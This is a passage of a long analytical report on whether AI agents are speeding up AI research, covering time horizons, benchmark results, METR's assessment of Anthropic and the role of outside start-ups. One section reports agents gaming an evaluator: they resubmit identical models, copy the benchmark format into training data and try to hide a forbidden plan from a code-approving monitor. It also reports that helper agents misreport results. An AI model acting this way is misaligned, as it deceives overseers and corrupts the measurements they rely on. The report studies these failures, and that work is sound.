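The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. This gives a capability return of 3.45. But the test tasks may not resemble the long, loosely defined work that people still do in AI research, so the true return could be much lower.

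Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in published research. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model does not include experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments could stop progress from accelerating even in the combinations where the model produces an explosion.

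The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combines four estimates of the rate, which range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefits depend on scale, such as the transformer, contributed a factor of 2,700. The other improvements contributed a factor of only about 2.6 over the whole period.

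Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how a fixed supply of chips could limit the gains from better algorithms. In their extreme case, capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further achieves nothing until the developer gets more chips. However, they also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they were building ever larger ones, and that researchers might look for methods that make better use of existing chips if the supply stopped growing.

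## Whether AI agents can do AI research today

Today's agents do some AI research better than skilled people and some of it badly, depending largely on how much a person has decided before the agent starts. People who argue about chips mostly assume that agents can do the research itself, or soon will be able to.

| Kind of work | Example | How the buyer knows it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering to a specification | Connect the training code to a copy of Excel | The code runs and passes its tests |
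| Optimisation against a score | Make the training code faster without changing its results | The score improves |
| Open-ended research | Find out why a model misreads financial tables, and what would cure it | An expert has to judge the evidence |

Most projects mix the three. A developer that wants better financial tables has to work out what is going wrong, try several fixes, and build the software for both.

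### Engineering to a specification

CORE-Bench tests a common engineering job in research, which is to rerun the analysis in a published paper from its code and data and confirm the results. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its own models, reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. In these tasks, however, the code was already written and the right answer was known.

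Agents can also do the engineering for new research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent working on them found the cause, a missing system directory, and fixed it. The only obstacle the researchers had to remove themselves was a bug in OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

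Anthropic describes a similar case from its own operations. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it probably shows better performance than is typical for Claude.

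Working code can still cause trouble later. Kirgis and colleagues' agents left their code scattered across many folders, and one agent saved an access token, which works like a password, among the project's files.

### Optimisation against a score

Anthropic gives each new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

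These results don't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and engineers have already tuned production code heavily. Recursive's agents gained less than 3% in a public speed contest in which people had already competed. The human figure is only a rough guide, because it measures how long a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, not how far that person could get in a month. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative because the task stayed the same, and it shows that Anthropic's models became far better at this kind of search within a year.

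Outside tests of optimisation include MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions, and the newer PostTrainBench, which gives agents a fixed time to train small language models to answer questions better. Agents can fail to use all the time they are given. According to a PostTrainBench leaderboard note quoted by Kirgis and colleagues, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

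### When people set the score and agents choose the method

Some projects give agents much more freedom. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one in which agents designed every experiment themselves. They had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, while the agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

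Anthropic calls this an open-ended research project, while Kirgis and colleagues class it as a task that a program can score. Both are partly right, because the agents had to invent methods, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether a method had worked. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, applied the same approach to ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave against its developer's intentions, such as lying under pressure or flattering the user. The three did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each failure, five agents built on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any results, train a small open model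 for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submit the model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code.

The evaluator ran three to five benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, it calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. It then combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 34%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. Chen and colleagues found that optimising a single benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere.

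For all ten failures, the agents' best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the tests.

The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures they worked on, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

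But the researchers could not see their scores and try again, while the agents could for two days. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas for each failure, so luck inflates it more, as in the earlier example of 100 runs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The result does show that agents can find good methods cheaply, since the model cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

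The agents' methods may also have degraded the models' capabilities. Anthropic says the methods improved behaviour without doing so, but its check could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 percentage points on a test. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance. A customer might get a model that is more honest but more often fails to follow the requested format.

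Chen and colleagues then ran 30 searches that started from a human researcher's idea and 30 that did not, and the two groups did about equally well. So agents may need little advice on where to start when a reliable score exists, although all of them had read the human literature on the subject. People still had to supply the score. The team read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark before accepting it.

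### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without giving them such a score, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. They have an agent try to answer the central question of a good unpublished paper, then ask the paper's authors to review the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent cannot have seen the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

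The first question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate because the data have changed. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its model, chips for experiments, and access to the web.

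The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personality paper got 2 and the alarm paper got 1. Collaborators surveyed beforehand had put the chance of at least a weak accept at 30%.

The agents' first ideas were good, and both reviewers said these resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when an early experiment failed. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It had 110 hours left, but instead of starting again it argued that no alarm using the model's inner workings could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The agent working on the personality question had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

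Both agents could ask an AI reviewer for comments. The reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, and it noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

An AI reviewer that can recognise poor research might be useful as a grader in reinforcement learning, which would let developers train agents on open-ended work. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Kirgis and colleagues would need to test the AI reviewer on good papers too.

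A repeat of the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex software, went wrong in similar ways. The agent found real data in which the patterns had shifted, an improvement on the earlier run. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail both in one case out of four. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits its use for frontier AI research. The original authors had taken months, and no human researcher attempted the same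 questions in six days with the same budget, so the experiment does not show how much worse the agents were than a person.

Still, the reviewers complained mainly about the agents' reasoning and choice of data, and more time might not have helped agents that left so much of their budget unused. The two agents also produced some minor findings that interested the reviewers, including that training a model only on the style of badly behaved answers did not make it behave badly in general.

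Anthropic has tested models' research judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour. For each one, it showed a model everything up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

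These were moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. A model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win about 42% overall if ordinary research contained equal numbers of both. It could still be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher usually cannot tell at the time whether the next step is a bad one.

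### What developers report about their own work

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the claim is mainly about engineering and optimisation.

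OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' agents succeeded at real tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. Some of these interventions may only have saved time on tasks the agent would have finished anyway.

The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably makes the rates too high, since the outcome of open-ended research is often the hardest to classify. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. Plans are much shorter than programs, so the share of text understates how much planning agents do, but the small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the direction.

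Anthropic's figures look more impressive, but they are compatible with the two rejected papers because they include open-ended tasks where success is easy to check. On the least clearly specified tasks, its staff's sessions with Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. These tasks include problems like the crash caused by a debugging setting, where nobody knows the cause in advance but everyone can see when the crashes stop.

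In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task under human supervision, which is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does none of it fully autonomously.

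Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models do the rating, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

The size of the increase also depends on the scale's cutoffs. If Claude had been just short of leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all past the cutoff by August. So a rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable, or that it does a quarter of the thinking. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its staff. These evaluators could rate a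 sample of the same tasks and check how often their ratings match the models' ratings.

Asking staff is not an easy alternative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report by Anthropic, cites earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

Developers also make claims that outsiders cannot check. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card (safety document) for GPT-5.6 does not mention this.

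### What a time horizon measures

METR calculates a model's time horizon by first timing skilled people on each task. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because task length is the time a person needs, a model with a 16-hour horizon may finish a 16-hour task in minutes.

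A simple version of the curve is:

success rate = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is how long the task takes a person and h is the horizon. METR also estimates how steeply the curve falls, which this version leaves out. A model with a 16-hour horizon would do as follows:

| Length of task for a person | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

A buyer who needs an 80% success rate could rely on this model for tasks of about four hours, a quarter of the headline figure.

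The time horizon of Claude models rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon to be at least 16 hours and said this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Estimates become unreliable at that point because few tasks are long enough to make a strong model fail. Suppose a model has a true horizon of 16 hours, and the collection contains ten tasks of that length. The model should pass five, but about a third of the time luck will make it pass three or fewer, or seven or more. Using only those ten tasks, METR would estimate a horizon of about 7 hours after three passes and 37 hours after seven. The estimate could change just as much depending on how METR scores a few disputed attempts, such as those where the model may have cheated. A difference between the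 estimates for two such models may therefore mean very little.

Even an exact time horizon would be weak evidence of how well agents can do open-ended research, because it is measured on software tasks with a definite result. A person who spends 16 hours on one of these tasks knows from the start what counts as finished.

### Why buyers should expect less than the score suggests

A benchmark comes with a clear goal, but a customer would have to write their own. The instruction "Improve our fraud model" doesn't specify how many honest payments the bank may block for each fraud it catches. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents the conference's review form and told them to write a paper good enough for publication. The agents still misjudged what that required, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

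The customer's data may also differ from the data in the test. In the alarm paper, the agent's method scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and 0.60 on real ones. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect alarm scores 1, so the method lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Checking an agent's work can use up much of the time the agent saves. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Someone has to check each result and, if it is wrong, do the task from scratch. The expected human time per task is the checking time plus 3.2 hours (40% of eight hours).

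| How the customer checks | Time to check | Expected human time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests, then a quick look | 15 minutes | 3.5 hours | 57% |
| Careful reading of the code and results | 2 hours | 5.2 hours | 35% |
| Repeating the main experiment by hand | 5 hours | 8.2 hours | none |

An agent with the same success rate can thus save most of the work or none of it, depending on the task. Engineering tends to fall near the top of the table and open-ended research near the bottom. The figures also hold only if the check catches every mistake. A wrong result that it misses may cost more than the task itself, for instance if a developer uses the result in a large training run.

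Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods their agents proposed. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents copied the benchmark's format into their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the program that approved the code. Only the resubmissions came close to winning.

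That rate is low, but Chen and colleagues used several defences. The operating system kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach, one monitor checked all code before it ran, and another checked the records afterwards. A customer without such defences would probably miss more cheating. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, which had no automatic score to exploit, the agents didn't cheat in any serious way. Helper agents invented or misreported a result in five cases, and the main agent caught the error each time.

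### A trial that would settle the question

A fair trial would start with a list of open research questions from several developers and universities, each with a budget and a deadline. An independent body would draw questions from the list at random, so that neither sceptics nor sellers could pick questions that suited them. It would then assign each question to several teams of three types: researchers without agents, researchers with agents, and agents alone. Every team would get the same computing power and time. Teams could also report that they had found nothing, an option that Kirgis and colleagues did not give their agents.

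The judges should be experts who have no stake in the question and don't know whether a person or an agent did the work. Hiding this is hard, because agents' prose is often easy to recognise. An editor could rewrite every report in the same plain format and remove details that reveal the author. Each report would need several judges. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

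Judges can also all make the same mistake, so the organisers should rerun the main experiment behind each promising result, on new data and on a larger model, before they count it as a success. They would also have to publish every attempt, because a company that sends many AI-written papers to a conference can announce the one that gets in and not mention the rest.

The size of the trial depends on the difference it has to detect. If researchers succeeded on 50% of the questions and agents on 10%, about 17 attempts of each type would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 40% and 20%, the trial would need about 80 of each. Kirgis and colleagues allowed $3,000 for each agent's model, so 80 agent attempts would cost $240,000 at that rate. Eighty people working six eight-hour days at $150 an hour would cost about $580,000. The mixed teams, chips, editors and judges would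 cost extra.

A frontier developer could easily afford this. It may be harder to persuade one to hand over real questions from its own research, because they would reveal what it is working on. Using unpublished academic papers avoids that problem, but they may differ from the work that matters most inside a developer. The results would also go out of date quickly, so the organisers should hold back some questions to test new models as they appear.

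## How much faster AI development has become so far

Agents that can do engineering but not yet open-ended research should speed up only part of an AI developer's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of the overall effect. It concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that AI probably causes most of the speed-up. The amount of code Anthropic produces has grown far more than twofold.

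These figures measure activity, output or progress. Activity is the work people and agents do, such as writing code. Output is the work they finish, such as a software release or an experiment with a usable result. Progress is how much more capable the models become each year.

Suppose coding takes 40 of the 100 hours in a research project, and agents make the coding ten times faster. The project then takes 64 hours, 4 for coding and 60 for everything else, so the team works 100/64, or 1.56, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only 1.67 times as fast.

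| Coding's share of the work | Whole project, if coding is 10 times faster | Whole project, if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 times as fast | 1.25 times as fast |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither shows what the engineers did with the time they saved.

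Outsiders can check only public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) contained traces of AI. The true share is higher because AI often leaves no trace.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. In the example above, the team could finish at most 1.67 times as many projects, so it would write at most 1.67 times as much code if each project needed the same amount. For code output to rise eightfold, coding would have had to take up at least 87.5% of the engineers' time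 beforehand.

It seems more likely that engineers now write more code for each useful result. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. Kwa draws a conclusion about researchers' speed from the eightfold figure, but says others at METR disagree.

Someone also has to check the extra code. In the open-source projects, a second person formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, though the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. These people may be keeping up their pace partly by checking less.

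### How much software people finish

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that publicly set them a target of doubling their output. Their pull requests rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The increase began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target, and reached twofold after about nine months of use.

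This is good evidence that the developers got more done, although AI may also write longer code for the same job. The developers also worked more, with their active days rising from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and the share of activity outside office hours rising from 7% to 11%. A pull request is also only a step towards a finished product.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who did not, and compared how the two groups' work changed. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

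The gains shrank at each later stage of development. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% rise in coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. At those rates, developers made more than twice as many commits per release as before. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) gives a wider gap, with 741% more code and 20% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues think human work delays the later stages. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. That value, used with equal weights in the function from the discussion of compute, would cap the gain at 26% however much work the AI did.

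They also found moderately more new apps in four major app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. That is weaker evidence of a bottleneck in development, since people have limited time to spend on apps. An AI developer can benefit from a better training method without millions of users, as long as the result holds up. No developer publishes a count of such results.

### From finished research to better models

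The best model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. That is faster than before 2024, but the rate has stayed fairly steady.

The index also gives a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from research. In the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of either training compute or software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and growth of 4.5-fold adds about 9.8 points. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, which adds 7.1. The total of 16.9 points a year is close to Epoch AI's figures, and compute accounts for more than half of it.

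Given this split, even much faster coding might do little for progress. In the example, coding ten times faster made research 1.56 times as fast. If λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.6, software then improves 1.31 times as fast. The software contribution rises from 7.1 points a year to 9.3, and the total from 16.9 to 19.1. The models would improve only 13% faster, which is too small a change to detect reliably in scores that jump with each release.

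More chips can produce a larger effect without help from AI researchers. If a developer's training compute grew tenfold a year instead of 4.5-fold and its research did not change, the index would rise by 22 points a year, or 31% faster.

Developers have more money to spend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. If developers spend that money on chips, staff, data and agents at the same time, progress would speed up just as they began to use more AI, even if the AI contributed nothing.

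### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI research, which the company reaches when AI doubles the pace at which its models improve. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross this threshold. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reported no sustained doubling of pace that the company could attribute to AI. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that month that progress was "drastically faster".

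Both statements can be true. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter essay, the Opus 5.5 card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Many people would call that drastic, but it is less than a doubling. The test also counts only the speed-up that AI causes, while Amodei was describing overall progress.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment on 5 November. It had access to scores for unreleased models, information on training compute and about 15 interviews with staff. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a speed-up by a factor of about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

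According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. METR also considered other possible causes. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but no faster than before. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but could not explain why it lasted.

These central figures put AI's contribution a little short of a doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. For AI alone to double the pace, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25. That is well within METR's range, so it is unclear from this evidence whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that the company probably had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from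 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that Anthropic's models had done so by 15 July.

Anthropic has since changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company says it has met the threshold. Anthropic bases this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

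### Doubts about the estimate

Epoch AI's index and METR's finding cover different models, which could explain why the index's steady rise seems to contradict the finding. METR included three unreleased models that are better than any public one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at a factor of about 1.7 before the newest internal models and 1.9 with them. A company that started behind can also speed up for a while without changing the industry's trend.

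The estimate could still overstate how much Anthropic's research has improved. Suppose its training compute grows at the industry's usual rate and its index responds to compute and software as Epoch AI's does. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, by about 32 points a year instead of 16.9, software would have to contribute 22 points a year instead of 7. That would require software efficiency to improve about 31-fold a year instead of threefold.

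Such a leap is hard to believe. Some of the gain may instead come from training the models on the kinds of task the index measures. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", and a model that has improved rapidly on those may have improved much less at choosing a research question.

Few outsiders can check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

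Staff gave much larger figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR drew these figures partly from informal Slack polls. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a similar survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

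The staff could be right about their own work even if progress only doubled. Twelve times the labour would raise research output only 1.85-fold if labour and experiment compute had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. But this explanation requires a serious shortage of experiment compute, and METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times as it received more information. The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

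### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even a true doubling could be a one-off gain. Cunningham and colleagues test whether progress can keep accelerating on its own by multiplying three numbers:

returns to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from software > 1

They set the first number, r, at 1 and the third at 6.5, the number of index points that come with each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so their threshold is 15% more research per index point. Their estimate of about 9% is below that, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

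The middle number is the weakest part of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for it, and the 9% rests on the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported. Staff now claim a twelvefold gain. If we assume, purely for illustration, that the model they now use scores eight points higher than the one in the calculation, the increase from four to 12 works out at 15% a point, right at the threshold. The claim of 12 is no more reliable than the claim of four.

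Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the number from spending, by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running agents by the value of a better model, measured in extra copies of the old one. Older studies imply that one index point is worth about 15% to 30% more copies. If agents took 10% of research spending, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Even at the higher value, agents would need half of research spending for each point to add 15%.

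This method points to much weaker feedback than the staff's claims do, but it has problems too. Its estimate of the value of a better model comes from two separate studies of different tasks and older models. It also assumes that developers already divide their budgets in the best way, which is doubtful when agents improve every few months.

The value of r may be out of date as well. OpenAI says the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort now grows faster than threefold a year. Suppose agents account for 5% of research spending and their computing power grows 100-fold in a year, while the other inputs triple. Total research effort then grows about 3.6-fold. If software efficiency still triples, r falls to 0.86 and the threshold rises from 15% to about 18%.

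METR's finding of faster progress could shift r in the opposite direction. If software now improves much more than threefold a year, each unit of research may achieve more than Cunningham and colleagues assumed.

Spending more on agents does not guarantee more discoveries. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

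### Figures that would settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues list data that developers could measure and publish. The most useful would be yearly series that separate research from spending.

| Figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Training compute for each model since 2024 | How much of the rise in scores came from chips |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score, at several model sizes | How fast software efficiency is improving |
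| R&D spending on staff, data, experiments and agents | How fast research effort is growing, and how much of it is AI |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much agents contribute directly |

The first two series would show whether, and by how much, software progress had sped up. The spending series would show whether the developer had simply paid for more research. Even together, these series would not prove that AI caused the change, because a developer might hire better researchers in the same year that it bought more agents.

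A developer could identify the cause by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, with the same number of chips for each team. After a few months, it would compare how many of each group's improvements still helped in a new test at a larger scale. This would directly measure how much research each index point adds. A developer that wanted to keep its methods secret could let an outside evaluator check the trial and publish only that number.

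## Whether outside sellers add to the pace, and whether they should sell

Outside sellers add to the pace of AI only when they supply something that developers would otherwise have got later, in a worse form or not at all. Without them, frontier developers would hire more recruiters, engineers and accountants to do all of this work themselves, and their models would keep improving. A developer that speeds up using tasks and agents it bought might therefore have sped up almost as much without them.

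### What sellers add and what they take

Outside sellers bring in extra money. Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026), an October survey on a Chinese business site, counts more than $3bn invested within six months in start-ups that want AI to improve itself, and more than $5bn since the start of the year. Some of that money will pay for experiments that a developer busy with its next release would never run. Sellers can also afford narrower specialists. An engineer who only builds imitations of office software might be idle half the year at one developer, but a seller with several customers can keep that engineer busy.

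However, many of these companies took their best people from the developers. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) traces Recursive's founders to Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Salesforce, and Mirendil's came from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the August changes at Google, which included the departure of Discovery Loop's founders, as a "sweeping rupture". The founders' work at Discovery Loop replaces work they would have done at Google. The Chinese start-ups in Huxiu's survey rely more on young university researchers, so they are more likely to bring new people into the field.

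Research start-ups also compete with AI developers for chips, but so far they take few of them. In July, Recursive agreed to spend $410m on Amazon's cloud service over several years, according to an Amazon press release (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 205 million chip-hours, or 25 times what the Allen Institute used for all of Olmo 3. But $410m is only about 2% of what OpenAI alone was projected to spend on research computing in 2026.

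### The replacement argument

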